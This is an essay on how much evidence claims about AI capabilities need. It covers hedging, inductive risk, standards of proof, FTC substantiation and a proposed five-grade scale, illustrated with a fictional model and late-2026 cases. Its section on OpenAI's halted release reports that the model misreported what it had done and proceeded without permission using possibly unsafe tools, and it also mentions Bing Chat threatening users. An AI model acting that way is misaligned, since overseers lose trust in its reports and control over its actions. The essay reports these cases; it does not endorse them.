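Speakers who can't meet the standard for a flat statement usually hedge. According to van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, a flat sentence signals that the speaker knows, and "probably" or "I think" replaces that signal with a weaker one. The speaker then has to justify only the weaker position. Hearers are also entitled to believe less. If they are told "Tern can probably write an attack", they may think the claim more likely true than not, but not believe it outright.

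Anyone who repeats a claim without its hedge has to justify the stronger claim. If Sedge reports that Tern probably can't write a working attack, and Marram says in a press release that Tern can't, a utility may ask Marram how it knows. Marram can't refer the utility to Sedge, because Sedge claimed only that it was probable.

"Could" is especially ambiguous in writing about AI. "Tern could stop a city's pumps" may mean that Tern has the ability, or only that the writer can't rule it out. An editor should choose between "Tern has stopped a test pump" and "nobody outside Marram knows whether Tern can stop a pump".

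Van Elswyk points out that hedging too much, though it doesn't break his rule, deprives hearers of a belief they could have had. A reporter who has multiplied the two factors of RSA-260 and still writes that Lu "claims" to have factored it avoids complaints, but she leaves her readers less sure than they should be.

"Marram says that Tern can write a working attack" satisfies all these rules once the reporter has read the announcement, but it can still mislead. Mandy Simons of Carnegie Mellon University, in *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition*, studied sentences in which a verb such as "hear" or "think" only indicates the source, and the main point comes after it. Maier and Bary, in *Three puzzles about negation in non-canonical speech reports*, give the example of someone who asks why John missed a meeting and is told that Mary said he was ill. Because the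 question was about John, the answer in effect tells the questioner that John was ill.

The effect of an attribution therefore depends on the question it answers. In an article about Marram's publicity, readers take "Marram says that Tern can write a working attack" as a report of what Marram said. Under the headline "Are your city's pumps safe?", they take the same sentence as a warning that the pumps are in danger. A reporter who doesn't want to give that warning should say in the same sentence that Marram has shown the attack to nobody outside the company.

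A reporter who attributes a claim accurately still deceives her readers if she leaves out evidence she has against it. For example, she might write "Marram says that Tern finds 60% of flaws", which is true, without mentioning that she has a log that shows 31%.

### How serious would a mistake be?

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true even in science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would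 not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis **inductive risk**.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. If tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, the probability that it is might be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children. A scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe therefore can't serve both the vet and the doctor. Jeffrey thought she should tell both of them the probability and let each decide.

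Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is what she says it is. Jeffrey answered that she needn't accept that either, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. His view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, for instance, and physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

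In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas objected that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for how people act on them. She also pointed out that scientists risk errors long before they reach a conclusion. Any given test trades false positives against false negatives, and only a better test can reduce both.

Suppose Tern sometimes crashes a controller without stopping the pump. If Sedge counts these runs as working attacks, it risks a false alarm, and if it doesn't, it risks false reassurance. If Sedge reports only a 12% success rate, a utility can't tell how Sedge counted those runs. Sedge could publish a strict figure and a lenient one, which would preserve much of Jeffrey's approach. But testers make many such choices and can't report every combination, so they should at least disclose the choices that would change the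 conclusion.

In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, Stephen John treats inductive risk as a question of what scientists owe their audience, and says Rudner's argument doesn't apply when that audience is the public. This fits AI news fairly well, because readers have too many different things at stake for a reporter to set a standard of evidence that suits each of them. The reporter can describe the evidence and let readers judge, as Jeffrey wanted, but still has to decide whether to publish.

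### A threshold for speaking

Jeffrey's method for choosing between two acts is to pick the one with the better expected result, and it leads to a simple rule for this decision. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C_false the cost of asserting it if it is false, and C_silent the cost of wrongly staying silent if it is true. Assume for now that true assertions, and silence about false claims, cost nothing. The expected costs are:

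asserting: (1 − p) × C_false

staying silent: p × C_silent

Asserting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_silent. Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_silent), and therefore

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_silent)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of making a false claim and the harm of withholding a true one. Suppose a reporter is considering whether to accuse Marram of faking Tern's results, and thinks a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as failing to report a true one. The threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. She is also considering whether to warn water utilities that criminals have an attack written by Tern. A needless warning would waste an afternoon, and failing to give a necessary one would be four times as bad, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If her evidence makes each claim 50% likely,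 she should send the warning and hold back the accusation. She is applying the same rule to both claims, so Marram would be wrong to call her inconsistent.

At 20%, though, she can't write "criminals have a working attack on your pumps", because that would be false four times in five. She can use the formula to decide when to give a warning, but her wording must still follow the rules of assertion. In an honest warning, she would write that criminals *may* have such an attack and explain why she thinks so.

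A good hedge also raises the probability needed to justify a flat statement. Suppose she could report instead that Marram's figure was wrong and that the company hasn't explained it. If Marram is innocent of faking, this does 1 unit of harm instead of 9. If Marram is guilty, it does 0.3 units, because readers learn less than they would from the full accusation. Silence is then best when the probability of guilt is below about 0.59, the careful version is best from there to about 0.96, and the outright accusation is best only above 0.96, rather than above 0.9 as before.

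The speaker also has to consider harm to other people. If Marram thought only of its own interests, it might fear losing investors by staying silent much more than it feared embarrassment over a mistake, and so announce results that were probably false. The harm from a mistake also depends on how often mistakes happen, since utilities will stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. The simple formula also ignores the harm that true statements can do. For example, naming an unrepaired controller might help attackers.

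### Standards of proof and the gatecrashers

Courts also require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. In *In re Winship* (1970), Justice Harlan explained that in a civil suit for money, a mistake in favour of one side is generally no worse than a mistake in favour of the other, but that in a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go free. US judges seldom put numbers on any standard except the civil one, so the other figures in this table are illustrative.

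| Standard of proof | Typical use in US courts | Rough threshold | Cost ratio that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil suits | Over 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending a parent's rights; civil fraud in many states | About 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | About 91% | 10 to 1, from Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer |

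Outsiders can use the courts' reasoning without their terms, and ask for more evidence when a claim has more serious consequences. "Tern scores slightly higher than Plover" may need to be only a little more likely true than false if nobody will do much about it. "Marram's chief executive lied to investors" should need something close to the criminal standard, because it could end a career and a newspaper can't test it at trial before publishing.

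However, a high probability doesn't always seem to be enough. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The other 501 had climbed the fence, and nobody had issued any tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, and offer no evidence except the count. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, which is enough for a civil verdict if the standard is only a probability above 50%. The organisers could then win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Most people find this unjust, and many still feel uneasy if 990 of the spectators were gatecrashers. Yet they would accept the word of a guard who says he saw the man on the fence, even if such guards are wrong one time in ten.

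One explanation is that the count has no connection to this man. It would have been 499 whether or not he was one of those who paid, while the guard probably wouldn't have accused him if he had used the gate. Another is that a verdict based on the count gives nobody a reason to pay, since paying would hardly affect a spectator's chance of losing the case. A third, based on Williamson's rule, is that the judge, like the holder of the lottery ticket, has good odds of being right but no knowledge.

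The intuition against relying on the count is sound for public accusations, because the accused should have something specific to answer. Some scholars think the intuition is wrong because following it leads to more mistakes. If 990 of 1,000 spectators were gatecrashers, judges would make 990 mistakes by letting everyone off and 10 by holding everyone liable.

Suppose 80% of past announcements like Marram's proved exaggerated. A reader can use that figure to estimate how likely this one is to be true, and a utility can use it to decide whether to buy Tern. But the figure does not entitle a reporter to write "Marram exaggerated", just as she could not call one spectator a gatecrasher merely because most of the crowd had not paid. She can report the 80% figure and then look for evidence about Tern.

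### What the FTC expects of advertisers

US advertising law comes closer to a working rule for capability claims than any court's standard of proof. The FTC (1984) policy on advertising substantiation requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. *Pfizer*, a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy, established the requirement. According to a law review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an unsupported claim breaks the law even if it turns out to be true.

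If an advertisement says that "tests prove" something, the company must have tests that prove it. If the advertisement mentions no particular kind of support, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering six things, often called the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of getting the evidence
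- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

The third and fourth factors correspond roughly to C_false and C_silent. The fifth adds that a speaker can often test a claim further before making it, which the formula leaves out. Suppose Marram tells utilities that Tern finds 60% of flaws with one attempt per program. If a utility dismisses its auditors because of this and the claim is false, its pumps may fail. If an attempt costs $20, another 300 would cost Marram only $6,000, so it would have little excuse for relying on a dozen. A claim that Tern writes clear reports could rest on much less evidence.

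Evidence that appears later doesn't undo the violation, but the FTC often sees little point in suing over a claim that has proved true. It will also consider later evidence that clarifies the evidence the company already had, but not entirely new evidence meant to fill a gap.

The public seldom benefits directly from this process, because the FTC requests companies' evidence privately and rarely makes an investigation public before it ends. But anyone can ask Marram what evidence it had on the day it made the claim. Critics should be ready to answer the same question. Somebody who declared on 7 April, without evidence, that Anthropic's severity ratings were inflated turned out to be right, but had no reasonable basis for saying so.

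### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Lawmakers have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they must decide what to do about dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. Many politicians, researchers and investors want "evidence-based" AI policy. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers make major commitments. The investor Martin Casado opposed new kinds of regulation until people understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

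Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also pay for much of the research on AI, and some harms are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before it exploded.

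Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with the tactics of tobacco companies, and quote a former head of research at British American Tobacco who called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that every industry demand for evidence is unreasonable. They also report that five of the seventeen people who wrote the article by Bommasani and colleagues had undisclosed industry positions (Bommasani was not one of the five). That is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

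The best argument for a high standard of evidence is that a low one rewards alarming claims. If a frightening claim is enough to produce a law, people with weak evidence have a reason to sound frightening, and so does a developer that wants its model to seem powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their book *AI Snake Oil*, which is that estimates of the probability of catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

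Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems (substantive regulation) from rules about the procedures they must follow (process regulation). Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can justify delaying a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which consists largely of such rules.

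The threshold formula shows why someone might support one kind of rule and oppose the other. A precaution has the same cost whether or not the danger is real, so it is worth taking when p, the probability that the danger is real, is greater than that cost divided by the harm the precaution would prevent if the danger were real. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm, while a ban costs 40 and would prevent 100. The reporting rule is worthwhile if p is above 5%, and the ban only if p is above 40%. A legislator who puts p at 10% should vote for the reporting rule and against the ban, and doesn't need to claim that the danger is real.

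Separating assertion from precaution therefore settles much of the dispute. Those who want early action can have precautions that impose little burden without claiming more than they know, and those who worry about hype can still insist on strong evidence before any official says that a model *is* dangerous. The separation also helps a little with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a legislator only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below 5%. The formula can't help, though, if they are right that even this judgment would have no basis.

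Evidence that a model is dangerous doesn't settle whether to ban or delay it, because a ban or delay would be expensive if the danger were imaginary, and waiting could be disastrous if it were real. People who agree about the evidence can still weigh those outcomes differently. Process rules also impose burdens. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for a company with billions in revenue but less so for a small laboratory covered by a badly drafted rule.

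Precautions can also make a model seem powerful, even if officials don't intend that. If California required special reports on Tern, Marram could advertise it as so powerful that the state had to step in. The state can make this harder by stating in the order that it wants the reports because nobody outside Marram knows what Tern can do.

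## A graded standard for capability claims

A reporter has to put a claim about a model into words, whereas a legislator can vote for a reporting rule without saying that the model is dangerous. The cost threshold helps the reporter decide whether to make a claim, but not which words her evidence justifies. Given the same evidence, one editor might write that a model "can" do something and another that it "reportedly can". Intelligence agencies and doctors faced this problem long before AI companies existed, and both developed scales that match wording to the strength of the evidence.

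### Scales from intelligence and medicine

NATO intelligence officers give each report a letter and a number. The letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source nobody can judge. The number rates the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information nobody can judge. The two ratings are independent, so a completely reliable source can give a report that is probably wrong (A5), and an unreliable source can give one that other sources confirm (E1). Fricker likewise advises hearers to judge the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of what it says.

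People find this hard. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in a 1968 study for the US Army that the great majority of ratings were matching pairs, such as B2. More recently, David Mandel and colleagues ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional analysts, who used the letter and number to judge how likely information was to be accurate. The more the two ratings conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another and the less consistently each judged repeated items.

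Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets writing standards for US intelligence analysts, defines seven terms for likelihood, including "likely" (55 to 80%) and "almost certain" (95 to 99%). Analysts rate their confidence separately, based on how good their evidence is, and may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The two can differ a lot, since a person can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

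The definitions are meant to keep people from reading different odds into the same phrase. In 1951 US analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. But definitions don't help much if readers have to look them up. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time without any guide, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the term.

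Medicine's GRADE system sorts the evidence for a treatment's effect into four levels, from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five problems: bias in the studies, conflicting results, evidence about the wrong patients or outcomes, too little data, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect. They decide separately how strongly to recommend the treatment, because doctors sometimes have to act on poor evidence.

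Raters have applied GRADE more consistently than NATO's scale, at least when they were trained to use it. Reem Mustafa and colleagues (2013) asked 25 raters to judge the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. The reliability of a single pair of raters rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fifteen of the raters belonged to the group that developed GRADE, so ordinary users may do worse.

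### Five grades of evidence

The following scheme for grading claims about AI models is a proposal. No newsroom or regulator uses it, and nobody has tested whether two people would apply it the same way.

1. **Developer statement only.** Marram says that Tern finds flaws in pump software and gives no details that anyone could check.
2. **Developer statement with method and denominator.** Marram also gives the model version, the tools, the scoring rule and the full number of attempts.
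3. **Partial outside corroboration.** Someone outside Marram has confirmed part of the claim from their own observation. A pump maker that reproduces the flaw counts, but a newspaper that repeats the announcement doesn't.
4. **Independent test with adequate access.** Sedge chose the tasks, ran the right version of Tern for long enough to test the claim, and was free to publish.
5. **Self-checking result or open replication.** Any competent person can check the result without trusting Marram, or unconnected teams have repeated the test.

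The table gives the strongest wording that each grade allows for each of the six kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happened once | "Marram says Tern found a flaw." | "Marram says Tern found a flaw in 300 attempts." | "Evidence suggests that Tern found a flaw." | "Tern can find such a flaw, as Sedge's test showed." | "Tern can find such a flaw." |
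| It happens at a stated rate | "Marram says Tern finds 60% of flaws." | "Marram says Tern found 30 of 50 flaws." | "Evidence suggests that Tern finds many flaws." | "Tern found 30 of the 50 flaws in Sedge's test." | "Tern finds about 60% of such flaws," or "reliably finds them" if the rate is near 100%. |
| It beats another model or a person | "Marram says Tern beats Plover." | "Marram says Tern beat Plover by 30 flaws to 24." | "Evidence suggests that Tern beats Plover." | "Tern beat Plover in Sedge's test." | "Tern beats Plover at this task." |
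| The model did it | "Marram says Tern worked alone." | "Marram says Tern worked alone with these tools." | "Evidence suggests that Tern did most of the work." | "Tern worked alone with these tools in Sedge's test." | "Tern can do this alone with these tools." |
| The model cannot do it | "Marram says Tern can't." | "Marram says Tern failed all 300 attempts." | "Evidence suggests that Tern rarely succeeds." | "Tern failed all 300 of Sedge's attempts." | "Many teams have tried, and none has succeeded." |
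| It will have an effect in the world | "Marram predicts fewer pump failures." | "Marram predicts this from a trial at ten utilities." | "Evidence suggests that failures may fall." | "Failures fell by a fifth in an independent trial." | "Tern reduces failures at utilities like these." |

The table never allows a flat "cannot", because failures only put an upper bound on a model's success rate. "Reliably" also needs a number to support it. If Tern succeeds on 59 independent tasks in a row, Sedge can rule out a success rate below 95% with the usual 95% confidence, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. After only 20 straight successes, Sedge can rule out only rates below about 86%.

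Each part of an announcement gets its own grade. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis earns Grade 5 for the theorem, because anyone with a large enough computer can check it. The claim that Claude wrote most of the proof gets Grade 3, because the proof's length makes any other explanation unlikely. Any claim about how often the model solves problems of that difficulty starts over at Grade 1.

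A claim's grade is different from its probability of being true. Anthropic's admission in its IPO filing that its models reached real computer systems is only Grade 1, but it is very probably true, because the company had little reason to invent it. A reporter can give the company's statement in one sentence and the reason to believe it in the next.

### Moving a claim up or down

GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating apply to capability claims with little change. A claim should lose a grade if Marram chose Sedge's tasks or could edit its report, two good tests conflict, the test used an easier task than the claim describes, the test included too few attempts, or unfavourable results are probably missing. Narrowing the claim is often better than lowering the grade. If Sedge tested Tern's March version, "the March version found 30 of 50 planted flaws" keeps Grade 4, while the same statement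 about April's version falls to Grade 3.

Only new evidence should raise a claim's grade, not repetition, the fame of the person repeating it or the passage of time. A result can gain one grade if it is too large for the test's weaknesses to explain, as with Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits. But no claim about a model's abilities should rise above Grade 3 on that basis unless someone outside the company has run the model.

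Every graded claim needs a date, a model version and a setup. A claim might read, "As of 5 December 2026, Tern's March version, in Sedge's harness with one attempt per program, had found 30 of 50 planted flaws (Grade 4)." Claims of inability go out of date fastest, because a better scaffold can turn failure into success without any change to the model. Someone should recheck them whenever the model or its tools change, and at least every six months. The six-month interval is arbitrary, but any fixed interval is better than none.

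Writers should publish a correction wherever the original claim appeared and explain whether the evidence changed or they misread it. They should do this when the evidence for a claim gets stronger as well as when it gets weaker. For example, a newspaper that wrote on 20 November that an Anthropic mathematician "claims" to have proved the Riemann hypothesis should have updated its readers once outsiders had checked the proof.

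The same table applies to denials and sceptical claims, with the critic's name in place of Marram's. "Tern is no better than Plover" is a comparison, so it needs the same evidence as "Tern beats Plover". A critic who has never used Tern can say that Marram has published no evidence, because anyone can check that, but the same critic's claim that "Tern can't do it" is only Grade 1.

### OpenAI's halted release

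On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. News reports disagreed on what that meant. Beaumont (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI was "delaying" the model. Zeff (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was "scrapping" the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. The CBS News headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, could mean either. Only a delayed model is likely to appear later, so a careful writer would have said just that OpenAI wasn't releasing the model as planned.

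According to Zeff, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Jain told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont's report gives no failure rates and doesn't describe the tests, so everything known about the model's faults was Grade 1.

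The announcement is more believable because OpenAI gave up an October launch by making it. But it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking cautious had some value. OpenAI also described the model as more capable than its earlier ones, and it gave up nothing by saying so.

The next day the Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Some of the comments went much further beyond the disclosed facts than others.

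| Comment | What the disclosed facts supported |
|---|---|
| Fazl Barez of Oxford thought "staying within scope" meant respecting the limits on what a system may do. | Supported as an interpretation. Barez said that OpenAI had not publicly defined the term, and Zeff's account fits this reading. |
| Barez said such flaws can pose serious risks, especially if the model can reach real data and accounts. | Supported as a statement about what such flaws could do, but not about how often this model would do it. |
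| Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. | Supported only in part. OpenAI had reported a fault, but nobody outside knew how often it occurred or how much harm it could do. |
| Baronchelli said that groups of agents could amplify a failure to respect boundaries. | Supported as a possibility, by research on groups and by the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed nothing about this model in groups. |
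| Baronchelli said the released information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. | Fully supported |
| Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see". | Not supported. By its own account, OpenAI had just stopped a release and had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier. |

Baronchelli's last comment is the most useful for a reporter because it shows how far the comparison with brakes holds. An editor looking for a short quotation would probably have cut that caveat and kept only the comparison. All three experts also called for slower deployment, independent oversight or regulation, but the table doesn't apply to those recommendations because they are about what people should do.

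OpenAI could have raised its statement to Grade 2 by publishing how often each model misreported its actions and on how many tasks. An outside tester with access to both models could have raised it to Grade 4.

### The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography

The second case is harder because the evidence is secret for a good reason. Most websites protect their traffic with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer would break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements.

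On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). Neither statement named an algorithm.

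The companies say the weaknesses exist, and the three agencies describe the discoveries as real. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). None of these officials said they had reproduced the work, so the claim is Grade 3. A reporter could write that evidence suggests researchers testing unreleased models found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use.

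The companies say researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", but they don't say what the models contributed, so "AI broke encryption" is a stronger claim than the developers made. They also say the discoveries were made "separately", which matters because two independent discoveries would make a third by someone else more likely. But the companies are keeping their methods and exact timelines secret, so outsiders can't check how independent the discoveries were.

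**How urgent is the danger?** The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The agencies wrote that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", which is a weaker denial because it would still be true if a few systems were under immediate threat. Reporters should quote these sentences exactly and attribute them.

Writers were most confident about which algorithms the attack affects, although they had the least evidence on that question. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He said he was reading between the lines. He based his inference partly on the NSA telling operators to look for several algorithms, including those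 curves. He also reasoned that the attack must work on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and nobody had mentioned progress on quantum computers.

The NSA might well have written much the same list without any new discovery. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the guidance doesn't say the listed algorithms are weakened, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. The list is therefore fairly weak evidence about P-256. The timing is better evidence, but it doesn't identify a curve.

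Other reports seemed to confirm the inference. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. That would be real evidence if the source had seen the attack, but readers can't tell whether the source saw it or only read Valsorda. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h sounds more confident in the headline than in the text, answering "No idea" to the question of how badly and noting that no public paper exists. The strongest wording these sources support is "some experts infer that P-256 is affected".

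Schneier added that cryptographers may call a system "broken" once somebody finds an attack that needs less work than its designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps, or about ten trillion years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second. An attack needing 2^100 steps would break P-256 in the cryptographer's sense but still take that computer about 40,000 years, while one needing 2^60 steps would take about a second. The word "broken" is therefore almost useless to the public without the number of steps the attack needs.

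Reassuring claims need the same care. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. "No public evidence" would have been accurate, since the evidence that mattered was secret. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement to suggest that their technology isn't close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. But Johnson also reports that nobody has disclosed whether the flaws weaken the affected standards or crack them completely. The statement supports only the claim that the research presents no immediate threat.

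A post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, shows why corrections matter. After a briefing, he wrote "Do not ignore this" and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, writes that Prince then walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. The post was defensible as advice, but many readers took it as a report that both systems had failed. A good correction would have said whether he meant it as advice or as a report.

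Anthropic's earlier work shows what a higher grade would take. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the cipher AES. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes the HAWK attack as extremely easy to verify. The HAWK result is Grade 5 because the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone with the code can check that it recovers the keys. The AES result only speeds up an attack, so experts have to examine the argument.

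### A proposal to narrow claims when the evidence is secret

Researchers at Oxford want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to adopt a similar principle. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. Their proposal covers claims that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or fit for release. It covers benchmark scores only when a paper uses them to support such a conclusion.

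Authors would list each safety claim and place it in one of three tiers. In the public tier, they release enough prompts, code and scoring rules for others to rerun the test, and can make the claim at full strength. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel examines the material, and the claim is "strong but qualified". In the restricted tier, not even a panel can see the material, so the claim may appear as background but can't support a conclusion that a model is safe to release. The paper calls this "right-scaling", which means weakening a conclusion until the evidence that others can examine supports it.

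Authors would also have to state which version they tested, in what environment and with which safeguards and tools, and how uncertain their results are. The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from unaffiliated academics and national AI safety institutes, and would start with at most five papers a year. A checklist and the list of claims would come first, because they need no secure facilities.

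The restricted tier is the best part of the proposal because it lets a developer keep a dangerous test secret, but not use that test as proof. The top tier is a little generous because releasing the code lets other people rerun a test, but doesn't mean anyone has. In the five-grade scheme, a paper that released its code would stay at Grade 2 until somebody outside repeated the work. A confidential panel that only read the files would raise a claim to Grade 3, and one that ran the model itself could raise it to Grade 4.

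Listing claims carefully doesn't make them correct, either. The paper's sample submission says training "reduces" a model's refusal rate, but the figures it gives show a rise from 71% to 94%.

The proposal's main weakness is that a conference has no power over what a company publishes on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect laboratories to cooperate because peer review gives their work a legitimacy that a company website can't. That may be true of research papers, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on its own website. A newspaper could already apply the restricted tier's rule to that announcement.

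### Speed, gaming and justified secrecy

Most claims about a new model will be at Grade 1 or 2 when they matter most. A proper outside test takes weeks, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. People can still act before a claim reaches Grade 4, because the grades limit only what they say. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and other organisations can sensibly speed up theirs on Grade 3 evidence.

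But acting early can mean rushing, and Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and can take down important systems. A warning that includes its grade helps a bank decide whether to work through the weekend or bring next year's project forward.

Developers will also try to game any scale that affects their publicity. Marram could technically meet Grade 2 by counting a night of 100 restarts as one attempt and reporting a 60% success rate. If the restarts are independent, Tern succeeds in only about 0.9% of restarts, because 1 − 0.991^100 is about 0.6. Marram could also hire five testers and publicise only the one that liked Tern, or release one checkable software patch and advertise the whole model as "Grade 5".

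People should grade claims, never models or companies, and Marram shouldn't grade its own claims. A report should give the number of testers and attempts, and define what counts as each. Two people should grade each important claim separately and publish any disagreement, which would also show how consistent the scheme is. A claim too vague to be false should get no grade, because otherwise Marram could avoid a low one by being vague.

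The strongest objection is about secrecy. A developer that finds a dangerous attack and hides the details gets a low grade, while a reckless one that publishes working code gets the highest. A low grade reflects only what outsiders can know, but customers and headline writers may read it as an accusation of dishonesty.

Confidential review would reduce the unfairness. Anthropic showed unrelated results, on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, to a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them in November. If a similar group examined the undisclosed weaknesses and published a short verdict, the claim could rise to Grade 4 while the attack stayed secret. The companies could also publish a hash of their findings now, as Anthropic does for software flaws.

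The government may make such a review harder. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography, and has proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continues. Cleared reviewers could still be competent and honest, but the NSA would help decide who could check a claim it had already endorsed.

Some of the unfairness would remain even with good reviewers, because a few secrets are too dangerous to show anyone. But a reporter can at least give the reason for the secrecy in the same sentence as the claim. "The companies say they found a weakness, and are withholding the details so that nobody can exploit it" is still Grade 1 wording, but it doesn't make a responsible developer sound evasive.
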